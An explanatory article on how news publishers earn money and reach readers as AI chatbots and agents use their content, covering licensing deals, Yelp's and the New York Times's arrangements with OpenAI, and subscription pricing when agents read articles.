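The AI company learns what the reader asked, which sources the answer used and what the reader asked next. A publisher paid per fetch learns only that a crawler came, and a publisher in Google's pilot gets a monthly sum. Bloomberg is in a much stronger position because its customers look things up on its own terminals, where it can see what they look up. AP sells its facts for other companies to display, so it gets paid but doesn't see the questions.

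A reporter's share is probably largest when the fact is exclusive, the customer can't wait and the seller can withhold it, as with AP's election data. When 20 outlets have the same news, the AI company can pay one of them or none and still keep the reader.

Some sellers are trying to regain direct contact with customers. Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses, licenses its content to OpenAI in a deal that includes a button in ChatGPT for requesting quotes from businesses such as plumbers. Yelp may therefore gain a sale as well as a fee. Rob Kelly expects the *New York Times* to settle with OpenAI on terms that let it sell subscriptions, games and recipes inside ChatGPT's answers.

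Readers may also let AI agents use the subscriptions they already have. The publisher would keep the monthly payment and could reach people who never visit its site. Havens (2026), in *Subscriptions in a world of agents*, expects at least one major news publisher to have built a significant new channel to readers this way by the end of 2027. Havens, an executive at Dow Jones, which publishes the *Wall Street Journal*, also warns that AI platforms could end up controlling the data, the readers' attention and the money.

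Publishers set subscription prices for human readers, who might open a few dozen articles a month. The *Financial Times* found a trial account that tried to open about a million articles in eight hours. That was presumably a scraper, but a subscriber's agent could also read far more than the subscriber would. Publishers may have to limit what agents can open or charge them by the article. They would then need to estimate what each article is worth to a reader without seeing the reader's question.
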